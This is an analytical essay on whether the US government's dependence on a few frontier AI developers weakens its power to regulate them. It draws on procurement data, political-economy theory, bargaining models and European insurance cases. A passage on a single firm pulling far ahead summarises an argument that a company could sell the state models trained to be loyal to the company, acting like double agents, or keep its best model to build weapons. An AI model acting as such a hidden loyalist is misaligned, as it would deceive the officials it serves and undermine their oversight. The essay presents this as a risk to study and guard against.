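# Does government dependence on a few AI firms weaken its ability to regulate them?

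## How governments came to rely on a few AI firms

Government departments use general-purpose AI models for office work, software development and military planning, and they buy the strongest models from private companies. The four most important developers in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Any law on the safety of advanced AI would bind these firms. The government is therefore both their customer and their regulator, and critics worry that it will regulate them less strictly because it needs their products.

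The reliance grew quickly. The Pentagon awarded contracts to all four developers, worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI and xAI, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, began offering Claude for one dollar per agency for up to a year (GSA, 2025). That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal site where staff can use commercial models, and the Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its workers, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (FedScoop, 2026).

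Two events in 2026 then strained the relationship. In February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which lets agencies exclude its products. In June a US export order took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline until the start of July, when the company restored access after the government had lifted the controls (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

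### Frontier models, dependence and safety rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, but an agency can still rely on it.

Dependence means how much a government would lose if it could no longer use a supplier's model, given the substitutes it has. The number of users is a poor measure of this. A million people who draft memos with Gemini could do much the same work with ChatGPT, while a small planning staff on a secure network that carries only one model would have no other model to use.

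How heavily a government relies on an AI firm depends largely on the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost capability involved in replacing one supplier's model with another's. When the health department cut off access to Claude in 2026, an employee of the Food and Drug Administration said the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that switching can waste work already done, a loss that suppliers' prices don't reflect. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, calls the problem behavioural lock-in. She says the discounted federal deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but staff build projects and habits around a tool and then stay with it because moving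 is a nuisance.

A safety rule is a binding public requirement on how a firm tests, secures, releases or reports on its models. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over contract terms about one customer's use, and either side could have won outright without changing what the law requires of any AI developer.

### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest route is a direct contract with an AI developer. The GSA has such agreements through OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals, and the Pentagon has its own. A reseller may process the order, but the agency knows whose model it is buying.

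Government agencies can also get AI models through a contractor's platform instead of directly from the developer. Goodwin and Salem (2026) report in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Palantir, a data-analysis firm with extensive defence work, has built Claude into its platforms, which the military has used in connection with operations involving Iran. In such an arrangement, the agency signs a contract with Palantir and pays it, and the contract may not name the model's developer.

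Cloud services add a similar layer. Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers, and Microsoft Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office software. Goodwin and Salem point out that both include Claude and are common across the federal government. Contractors may add another layer. FedScoop reports that the agency that runs Medicare took up a OneGov deal with Amazon's cloud business, and that GDIT, the contractor that manages the agency's cloud systems, moved the work across. The deal concerned cloud services in general, but if the agency later switched on a model in Bedrock, both GDIT and Amazon would stand between its staff and the model's developer.

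These indirect routes hide how far reliance goes because purchase records name the seller, who may not be the model's developer. An order for Palantir software or Copilot licences is recorded under Palantir or Microsoft, so a count of contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI will miss it. The seller may also switch to another developer's model, which changes whom the agency depends on without any new purchase. To find out what would stop working if one developer withdrew, an official has to ask every software supplier, and those suppliers have to ask theirs.

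Goodwin and Salem go further, arguing that an agency could never confirm that all its programs and their components were free of code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Nobody can reliably tell such code from human work. This is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to prove it has removed a supplier. It adds less to dependence, because finished code keeps running after the programmer loses access to Claude. Using a model indirectly does not always make switching harder either. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock can choose another model there, though it still relies on Amazon.

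### The scale of use

GenAI.mil has grown faster than any other federal use of AI on record. It had 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 1.7 million users by 1 September, out of about 3 million staff with access. Later that month, a senior official said more than 2 million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). That figure may not be comparable with the others, because some of the earlier counts included everyone who had ever tried the platform.

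The average user seems to have done little with the platform at first. In June the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, said that over 1.6 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in six months. Even 90 million prompts would come to fewer than 60 per person, or about two a week. The department also reported hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, so some use may be heavier than the average suggests. The military version of ChatGPT, which joined the platform on 31 August, supports unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the department. Losing it would slow a great deal of routine work but would not by itself stop a military operation.

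The best government-wide figures come from OneGov and measure access. GSA says OneGov's AI agreements have made these tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. FedScoop found that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, and that OpenAI alone reported over a million users across federal, state and local government. The OneGov and Pentagon totals may include some of the same people, so adding them would be misleading.

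Low prices were a major reason agencies came to rely on a few AI firms. The GSA says it launched the deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. At a dollar or less per agency, few had reason to refuse. The terms have since begun to change. OpenAI's agreement, which runs for 27 months from October 2026, gives agencies 50% off its charge for each token, the word fragment developers use to measure usage. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google has kept its price of $0.47 per agency, but only until 28 February 2027, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

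Tillipman had warned before these renewals that agencies would lose their leverage once staff had come to rely on the tools. The new prices are consistent with that warning but do not prove it. Nobody expected the one-dollar price for a frontier model to last, and a 40% or 50% discount with no spending commitment is not a harsh offer. Agencies' costs have clearly become less predictable, however. The analyst firm Gartner, cited by FedScoop, finds that charging by the token makes bills hard to forecast because vendors do not explain well how they count tokens.

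The health department gives better evidence of dependence among civilian agencies. In October 2026, with the dollar deal about to expire, it announced plans to award Anthropic a contract without competition so that its workforce could keep using Claude (Bruce, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, 2026). The department meant to hold a broader competition later, but it judged that a gap in service would be worse than buying from a single bidder. Use elsewhere was more tentative. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, listed Claude only as a pilot (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026).

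Britain is a smaller example. In late 2024, its Government Digital Service ran a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial is too old to indicate present use, but it shows a second government using an AI firm's models through another supplier. Microsoft supplied Copilot to the departments, and Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time.

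### How many suppliers, and how good are the substitutes?

A few companies have led the American AI market for years. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Corrigan expected the industry to become less competitive because the largest firms control much of the computing power, data and distribution that newcomers need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own large cloud services through which customers can use other developers' models.

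Corrigan also worries that these firms, which have all pursued ever-larger language models, could end up selling nearly identical technology with the same blind spots. That would be a problem for regulators because one flaw might affect every supplier at once, though it would also make it easier for buyers to replace one product with another.

The Pentagon treats the leading models as similar, though not equal. GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and officials talk about using each model's distinct strengths and avoiding "vendor lock", according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Having three suppliers on one platform should make it fairly easy to switch between them for unclassified office work.

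In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (Lyons-Burt, 2026). xAI had signed an agreement to supply Grok for those systems, but people familiar with the matter doubted that it was a like-for-like replacement. Google and OpenAI already sold models to the Pentagon for unclassified systems and were still discussing wider access. Although several developers had capable models, the military relied on a single supplier for classified work, where losing one would do the most harm. Even a rival model that performs about as well on general tests needs security clearance for the network, and someone has to connect it to the software already there.

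### What a government could lose

A government that depends on a few AI firms might lose bargaining power, independence of judgment, or the willingness to impose safety rules. It could lose any one of these without losing the others.

Bargaining power is the ability to get favourable terms because the other side would lose more if talks failed. Agencies bargain over price, permitted uses, security and the right to leave the contract. Their bargaining power weakens as their alternatives to a deal get worse. A loss of bargaining power is the easiest loss to observe because it should appear in the contracts.

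An agency can lose its independent judgment even when it pays a fair price. It may have no way to assess a model except by relying on what the developer tells it, or its staff may start to defer to the model's advice. Goodwin and Salem cite research in which people tended to trust AI recommendations over human judgment even when they knew the AI might be wrong. They also argue that choices about how to set up an AI system now amount to policy, and that officials make those choices during procurement, when the public cannot comment as it can on a proposed regulation.

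Governments would be less willing to regulate if legislators or regulators held back a safety rule for fear of delaying or antagonising a supplier they need. This loss of willingness matters most for regulation and is the hardest loss to detect, since there is little record of a rule that nobody proposes. Officials also have other reasons to oppose rules. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer, who rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026 by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Someone who feared a foreign rival could hold that view without using any American firm's products.

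### One government, many bodies

"The government" in this debate covers agencies that buy models, regulators that write and enforce rules, prosecutors who bring cases, legislators who pass laws and courts that decide disputes. Some of them need the firms more than others. A prosecutor who uses ChatGPT to summarise documents would lose little by taking OpenAI to court, while a commander whose planning software runs on one model would have far more to lose in a dispute with its developer.

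Federal agencies treated Anthropic very differently in 2026. In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated that the company and President Trump were "in tune", but the Pentagon's Emil Michael then said that it was still a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Within weeks, the health department was preparing its no-bid award. The courts also disagreed. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, however, backed the company's removal from the Pentagon's supply chain on a broad reading of a procurement security law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor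 Speech*.

Separate branches of government can still rely on the same supplier, however. Congress, the federal courts, executive agencies, and state, local and tribal governments can all use the GSA's agreement with OpenAI. A state legislature drafting an AI safety law can buy ChatGPT on the same discounted terms as the Pentagon.

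## The case that dependence weakens regulation

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that a government can go easy on business without being threatened. Other research in politics and economics suggests that reliance on particular companies could add to this effect. Companies may take over a public function that the state can then no longer perform, officials may protect a market because they use it to govern, and a supplier may impose worse terms on a buyer that has built its work around the product.

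### Officials anticipate the reaction

*Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises Lindblom's argument that a government cannot order companies to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. Any reform that makes investment less attractive is therefore automatically punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy. Some voters might like the minimum wage doubled overnight, but no party would do it, because jobs and capital would leave. This would happen even if companies did not coordinate or lobby.

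Political scientists call this structural power. In *Bringing Power Back In*, Paster (2015) explains why it would work on elected governments in particular. Their tax revenue and chances of re-election both depend on economic performance, which in turn depends on decisions that firms make separately. Governments that know this avoid policies business dislikes and ask business groups what would encourage investment.

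The same reasoning applies to AI suppliers. Suppose a regulator considers requiring six months of outside testing before a developer can release a frontier model. Agencies would receive new models later, and some developers might keep their best ones off government systems to avoid the trouble. Officials who rely on those models can foresee this and may soften the proposal before anyone outside government hears of it.

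But Lindblom's argument covers any industry that supplies jobs and growth, so AI firms would have structural power even if no agency had ever bought their models. Government dependence adds to that power only if officials also fear losing the AI tools they use.

Woll (2019), in American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, argues that the use of a company's products can bias political decisions in its favour even if the company never lobbies. Woll gives Amazon's cloud service for the US government as an example of a product the state now uses directly. To support the argument, Woll says that lobbying explains less than people assume, citing research by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues on nearly a hundred randomly chosen American policy issues. The research found almost no relationship between the money spent and whether policy changed. Woll also says that governments designed the bank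 rescues in the 2008 financial crisis themselves, often against the wishes of individual banks.

Woll also describes "drift", a term from the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson for leaving a rule unchanged while the activity it covers changes. Drift would suit AI developers because their products change within months, so a regulator loosens a rule just by putting off an update. Governments also have reason to hold back because they want strong domestic companies so that they don't have to rely on foreign ones. Woll expects most politicians to prefer powerful companies at home to foreign influence.

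Direct tests of structural power have given mixed results. Paster reviews a 1991 study of American corporate taxes by Quinn and Shapiro, who found that tax cuts followed business spending on elections but not falls in investment. A year later Swank, using data from 16 rich democracies, found that low investment did lead to corporate tax cuts. The effect was small, though larger in economic crises. Paster adds that early versions of the theory were almost impossible to test because they treated business power as constant and required no visible action. Accounts of AI policy can also become impossible to test if they count both a weak rule and the absence of a rule as proof of the firms' power.

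### The state hands over a function and cannot take it back

Busemeyer and Thelen (2020), in *Institutional Sources of Business Power*, describe institutional business power, the influence that firms gain because the state has delegated public functions to them. It differs from structural power, which comes from a firm's place in the economy, and from instrumental power, which comes from lobbying and campaign money.

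When a government chooses to have companies provide a service, it has less reason to maintain its own ability to provide it. The companies help make policy for the sector because they know how the service works. Officials who fear an interruption pay increasing attention to what the companies need to keep operating, and the public gets used to the arrangement. Each step makes the original decision harder to reverse, so the government becomes the more dependent party.

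In one of Busemeyer and Thelen's examples, German vocational training, firms train apprentices on the job while public schools teach the theory. Over time the state lost the capacity to set up large-scale public training, and the cost of doing so rose. Firms take part only as long as it suits them, so the state has reason to take seriously any hint that they might stop.

Buying software is not always delegation in this sense. A civil servant who drafts a letter with ChatGPT still does the work and could do it without ChatGPT. The theory fits better where a model does work that the agency no longer has the staff or skills to do, such as sorting intelligence reports faster than any human team could. It would also fit a regulator that relied on developers to test their own models because it had no testers of its own.

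### Officials protect the tools they govern with

The European Central Bank is an example of how one part of a government can end up defending an industry against another part. After the 2008 crisis, the European Commission proposed a tax that would have covered repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities. It also wanted to restrict securitisation, which is bundling loans and selling them to investors. Both markets were central to the crisis. Several years later, the tax proposal was much weaker and exempted repos, and the EU had made reviving securitisation a priority.

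Braun (2018), in *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance*, attributes much of this reversal to the ECB. The ECB steers interest rates by trading with private banks, and it relies on these two markets to do so. If the tax had damaged the repo market, the ECB would have had less control over the economy. In an interview with The Syllabus, Braun recalls that the ECB opposed the tax, arguing that it would make repos harder to trade. The ECB did even more to support securitisation. According to Braun (2020), in *Central banking, finance and power*, it accepted securitised loans as collateral, bought some of them as a signal of support, and collected data on individual loans to help standardise the market. In 2017, EU legislation recognised a "simple, transparent and standardised" form of securitisation, although investors had recently called securitised assets toxic.

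Braun calls this infrastructural power. A central banker defers to it for fear of losing a policy instrument, whereas a finance minister who defers to structural power is worried about growth. This explains why the Commission and the ECB disagreed about the tax even though both wanted a healthy economy.

The evidence consists of ECB documents from 1999 to 2017 and 14 interviews with officials and market participants. Braun acknowledges that there is no direct proof and no way to observe what would have happened otherwise, so the case rests largely on the order of events. The ECB may also have believed that these markets were good for Europe, apart from any benefit to its own operations.

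In AI policy, a defence ministry that plans operations with frontier models would be like the ECB if it argued inside government, without prompting from developers, against a rule that would delay those models. The ECB was protecting markets and had no need to favour any particular bank, which suggests that a government can also be harsh towards one AI supplier and lenient towards the industry. The Pentagon fit that pattern in 2026, when it excluded Anthropic while its top AI officer opposed a slowdown, though fear of foreign rivals could also explain that opposition.

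### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one party to a deal makes an investment that is worth much less outside the deal, and the other party uses this to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day and another $1,500 to run, so the price just covers the owner's costs. The owner's next best offer is from a second publisher, who would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim hard times and cut its payment almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day that the contract promised to the owner.

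The second publisher reduces the amount the owner has at risk, even if it never uses the press. Without that publisher, the owner's best alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, where it would bring in $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000.

In this example the customer squeezes the supplier. Klein and colleagues think the reverse may be more realistic, because a newspaper that cannot quickly find another press would lose a great deal if its printer stopped. The printer can invent breakdowns or maintenance costs and ask for more money. Victor Goldberg had described the customer's position in 1976, in a passage quoted in *The holdup game* (2020). A firm can pick among several suppliers before it chooses a site for its plant, but afterwards its supplier is "isolated to some degree from competition" and can hold the firm up.

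A contract gives only partial protection. Klein and colleagues point out that the printer can threaten to remove the press even if that would be illegal, because the newspaper would suffer heavy losses before a court could act. Buyers who foresee the danger may pay for standby facilities, avoid tying themselves closely to one supplier, or buy the supplier. Newspapers generally own their presses for this reason, while book publishers, who can wait and can use a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not.

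Government users of AI differ in how much they would lose if a developer left. An office that writes policy memos would lose little, but a military staff on a classified network would lose most of what it spent on fitting the model into its work. The developer may also have hired staff with security clearances and adapted its model for the military, in which case the government could exploit that investment to demand better terms.

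Hold-up theory is mainly about money, and a higher price does not weaken any safety rule. But a supplier could instead ask for political help, such as the agency's support in opposing a testing requirement. The agency might prefer that to a higher bill, because the harm from an unsafe model would fall mostly on other people.

### A worked example of bargaining power

John Nash's bargaining solution shows how dependence could change the outcome of a negotiation. It starts from each side's outside option, which is what it is left with if the talks fail. Suppose an agreement between a government and an AI firm would create 100 units of value. Without one, the government loses 60, because it has built its work around the firm's model, and the firm loses 20 in wasted investment.

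An agreement is therefore 180 units better than a breakdown: the 100 it creates plus the 80 in losses it avoids. Nash's solution, in its simplest form, splits this gain equally. Each side ends up 90 better off than if talks had failed, so the government gets −60 + 90 = 30 and the firm gets −20 + 90 = 70. In general:

Government's share = (100 − government's loss + firm's loss) / 2

| Situation | Government's loss | Firm's loss | Government's share | Firm's share |
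|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has invested | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Government depends on the firm | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| A second supplier is available | 10 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Government can impose a sanction | 60 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The government and the firm would split the value evenly if they bargained before either had invested. Dependence lowers the government's share by 20 units, even though the model is as useful as before. A second supplier that reduces what the government would lose without a deal to 10 raises its share to 55, even if the government never switches. A sanction that would make the firm lose 100 raises the government's share to 70 while its dependence stays the same. A government can therefore depend heavily on a company and still have the stronger bargaining position.

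These results assume that each side believes the other's threats. A firm that would lose most of its revenue by walking out may not be able to make that threat convincingly, and a sanction is a weaker threat if a court might strike it down. In 2026, for example, courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The last row also assumes that the government can punish the firm without adding to its own loss. A sanction that drives other developers away would work less well than the table suggests. Finally, Nash's solution rules out failed talks, such as those between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because under it two sides that know each other's losses always reach a deal.

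The largest assumption is that safety rules are negotiable. The official who buys a model cannot promise what Congress will enact, and Congress does not need a company's consent to pass a law. Even if the rules were negotiable, dependence might make the government pay more for them without weakening them. Suppose a testing rule is worth 30 to the government and costs the firm 20. Both sides can gain from adopting it if the government pays the firm enough to cover that cost, whether the government would lose 60 or 10 if negotiations failed.

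Dependence weakens a testing rule in two situations. The first is when the government cannot pay the firm to accept the rule, as is usually the case with laws, so it has to choose between the rule and reliable service. The second is when the agency that negotiates with the firm cares less about safety than the public does. If the agency values the rule at 10 and the rule would cost the firm 20, the deal will leave the rule out, however much it is worth to everyone else.

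A second supplier also gives less protection against a firm withholding its models than the table implies. It helps when one firm objects to a contract, because the others can take over the work. But a safety rule binds every developer, and if they all oppose it and withhold their models, the government loses every supplier at once.

### One firm far ahead

Today's AI developers are close competitors. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. The essay is about what would happen if that changed.

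The argument is that as AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud and guiding weapons, governments will need AI of similar strength to defend themselves. As long as several firms have comparable models, one firm's model can help guard against another's. But if AI comes to speed up AI research enormously, as it may, a lead of a few months could mean a vast gap in ability rather than the slightly better product it means now. The police and the military might then depend entirely on the leading company, including for protection against its own AI.

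Cotra describes two ways the company could use that position. It could sell the government a model trained to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, which would be something like placing foreign double agents throughout the state. It could also keep its best model to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. Either would go far beyond weak regulation, since the government might be unable to enforce any rule against the company.

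Nash's formula gives a similar result if the losses from a breakdown are unequal enough. If the government would lose 200 and the firm nothing, the government's share is −50. It would accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if it had never dealt with the firm, because a breakdown would be worse.

This argument depends on very fast progress once AI can do AI research. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this. If progress is slower, rivals can catch up and the government keeps its alternatives. Cotra would like the law to require developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking compliance. Keeping several companies level is another possibility, though Cotra warns that a closer race would leave them less time for safety work. On this account, the timing of a rule matters as much as its content, because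 a government that waited until one company was far ahead might be unable to impose either of Cotra's requirements.

### Health insurance in Belgium and France

The claim that the state's dependence keeps growing has been tested outside AI. *Delegation, deregulation, and business power* (Benoît, 2024) compared Belgium and France, where private insurers took on a larger share of health costs as public budgets tightened. The insurers gained political power in Belgium, but in France policymakers eventually regained control.

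Belgium delegated to its mutual benefit societies, non-profit bodies that already administered the public insurance system. They began to sell extra cover for costs the public system no longer met in full, and governments tacitly encouraged this because it made spending cuts less visible. Total premiums rose from 5 billion Belgian francs in 1987 to 12 billion in 1995, and by the end of the 2000s about 90% of the population had one of these policies.

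Commercial insurers complained to the European Commission that the societies dominated the market, and in 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium. The government had an outside reason to reduce its dependence, and commercial insurers were ready to compete, yet it sided with the societies. The societies had agreed on a common position and sought support from allied parties and unions. Opening the market would also have forced ministers to admit that they had been privatising health cover. The resulting law let commercial insurers compete in a small segment, mostly hospital and dental care.

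France considered a similar arrangement in the early 1980s and rejected it, partly because its mutual societies were too many and too small to run a monopoly. In 1989 it created a regulated market, supervised by a specialised body and open to any insurer that followed the rules. Benoît calls this deregulation, although it came with considerable regulation. The market grew to €38.3 billion in premiums by 2020, so the French state came to rely heavily on private cover too.

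French insurers nevertheless struggled to resist the state. They had different business models and could not agree on a strategy, and each feared that refusing would give its competitors an advantage. They also needed tax exemptions and permission to operate. They accepted a scheme to cover poorer patients in 1999 and further obligations in 2004. In 2019 the government fixed prices for a range of dental, optical and hearing care so that patients would pay nothing themselves, and President Emmanuel Macron warned insurers not to recover the cost through higher premiums. By then, official reports were discussing whether the state should take over the sector.

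Benoît drew on policy documents and about 60 interviews originally conducted for other research, and offers the comparison as an illustration of the theory. A comparison of two countries cannot establish what causes business power to rise or fall. European law also helped to remove the French societies' early privileges, so domestic design was not the only cause. The French case is still evidence against any claim that reliance on private firms must steadily weaken the state. It does not show that a government can easily undo delegation, because France had never delegated the task in the way Belgium had.

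Government use of AI resembles both systems in part. GenAI.mil offers models from three competing developers, which gives officials some of the choice that French policymakers had. The classified network that carried only Claude in February 2026 was closer to the Belgian arrangement. Security approval keeps newcomers out of such networks, much as the societies' legal status kept out commercial insurers. France also set up its supervisor while the market was taking shape. A government that buys models first and writes safety rules later would have to build supervisory expertise when its agencies already relied on the firms.

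## The case that the state keeps the upper hand

French insurers needed the state's permission to operate, and AI developers need the state in many more ways. It controls where they can sell, which foreign staff they can hire and when they can offer shares to the public, and it can legally compel them to act. On this view, a government that uses Claude or ChatGPT every day can still regulate Anthropic and OpenAI, because either company would lose more than the government in a serious conflict.

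### What the firms need from the state

The Commerce Department can restrict sales of a model abroad. The export order of June 2026 covered two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Developers also need chips and somewhere to run them. Export rules affect whether an American company can install the best chips overseas, and a data centre at home needs building permits and a grid connection, often from state or local authorities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. A company with plans that large has a lot to lose from a change in permitting or trade policy.

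To help pay for such plans, Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company cannot sell them until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission takes effect. A delay would be inconvenient, but the company could withstand it, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

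Legislatures and courts also decide who pays when AI causes harm. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A law that made developers fully liable could therefore threaten a company's survival, and a cap on liability would be worth a lot to it.

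Anthropic has told investors that some of these powers could harm it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Companies include even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is not a forecast. But most of these risks would exist even if no agency used Claude.

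The government cannot simply combine these powers, because each body that holds one has its own legal limits. The SEC, for example, cannot legally block a share sale to help the Pentagon get better contract terms.

### A small customer with strong sanctions

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $17 billion in the third quarter, so the agreement's maximum value was about 0.6% of revenue for the nine months. Third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day, which makes that maximum roughly one day's sales.

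In the third quarter of 2025, the Pentagon's $200 million contract was equal to 14% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue. A year later, it was equal to about 1% of quarterly revenue. Over that year, the threat of cancelling the contract lost most of its financial force, even though the military was using Claude more.

The ceiling leaves out other agencies and any sales through companies such as Palantir. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those buyers may have been public bodies. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that no single customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months. If Anthropic counts all federal agencies as one customer, that would limit the federal government's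 direct payments to 10% of revenue in that period.

SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, earns a far larger share of its revenue from the government. Federal agencies provided 20.9% of its revenue in 2025, down from 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The 2025 share comes to $3.9 billion of about $18.7 billion in total revenue. That total includes xAI and the social network X, so the older space business probably got a higher share of its revenue from the government.

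SpaceX warned investors that the government could declare it ineligible for new contracts. It also said that a falling-out with the Trump administration could damage its government business, while too close a relationship might put off foreign and commercial customers, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). So a dispute over Grok could put SpaceX's rocket contracts at risk. But the government would find it hard to stop buying from SpaceX. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch programme and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. SpaceX has also told investors that it might prioritise its own plans for data centres in orbit over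 new government work, according to Semafor.

Purchasing therefore gives the government weak leverage over Anthropic, and leverage over SpaceX that would be expensive to use. Licensing and sanctions are stronger because they can affect sales to other customers. If an order stopped all of Anthropic's sales for a week, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate, more than six times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement, while its costs continued. Fried points out that many customers pay by usage and make no multi-year commitment, while Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing capacity even if it goes unused.

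Anthropic's own accounts of how much harm the supply chain risk designation did differ. In March 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That month a lawyer for Anthropic told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports that the company also said the government's retaliation could cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage in court while reassuring its customers.

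The sales figures seem to fit Amodei's account better. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing. Nobody can tell how much faster sales would have grown without the dispute.

A sanction can also worry a developer's customers. Figma, which makes design software, told investors that the designation might hurt its sales to the government because it had built AI features on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Other software companies that sell to agencies have the same reason to avoid a developer in trouble with the government.

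### What the law can force a developer to do

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that whether the Act allows this depends on which power the government uses and what it demands.

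The government's most established power lets it go ahead of other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and it could give them earlier access to Claude, though they would get the same product as everyone else.

The Act also lets the president make companies accept contracts and control how they distribute goods and services. During the Korean War, the government used this authority to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Courts have rarely considered how far the authority extends. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that governments had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

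The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. It could argue that Claude without Anthropic's limits is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that the Act does not clearly allow the government to demand a product the company does not offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation makes the government's position slightly stronger on this question.

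An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and by default the regulations let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about training, a question courts have not settled. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, though the FBI relied on a different law that gave it less authority.

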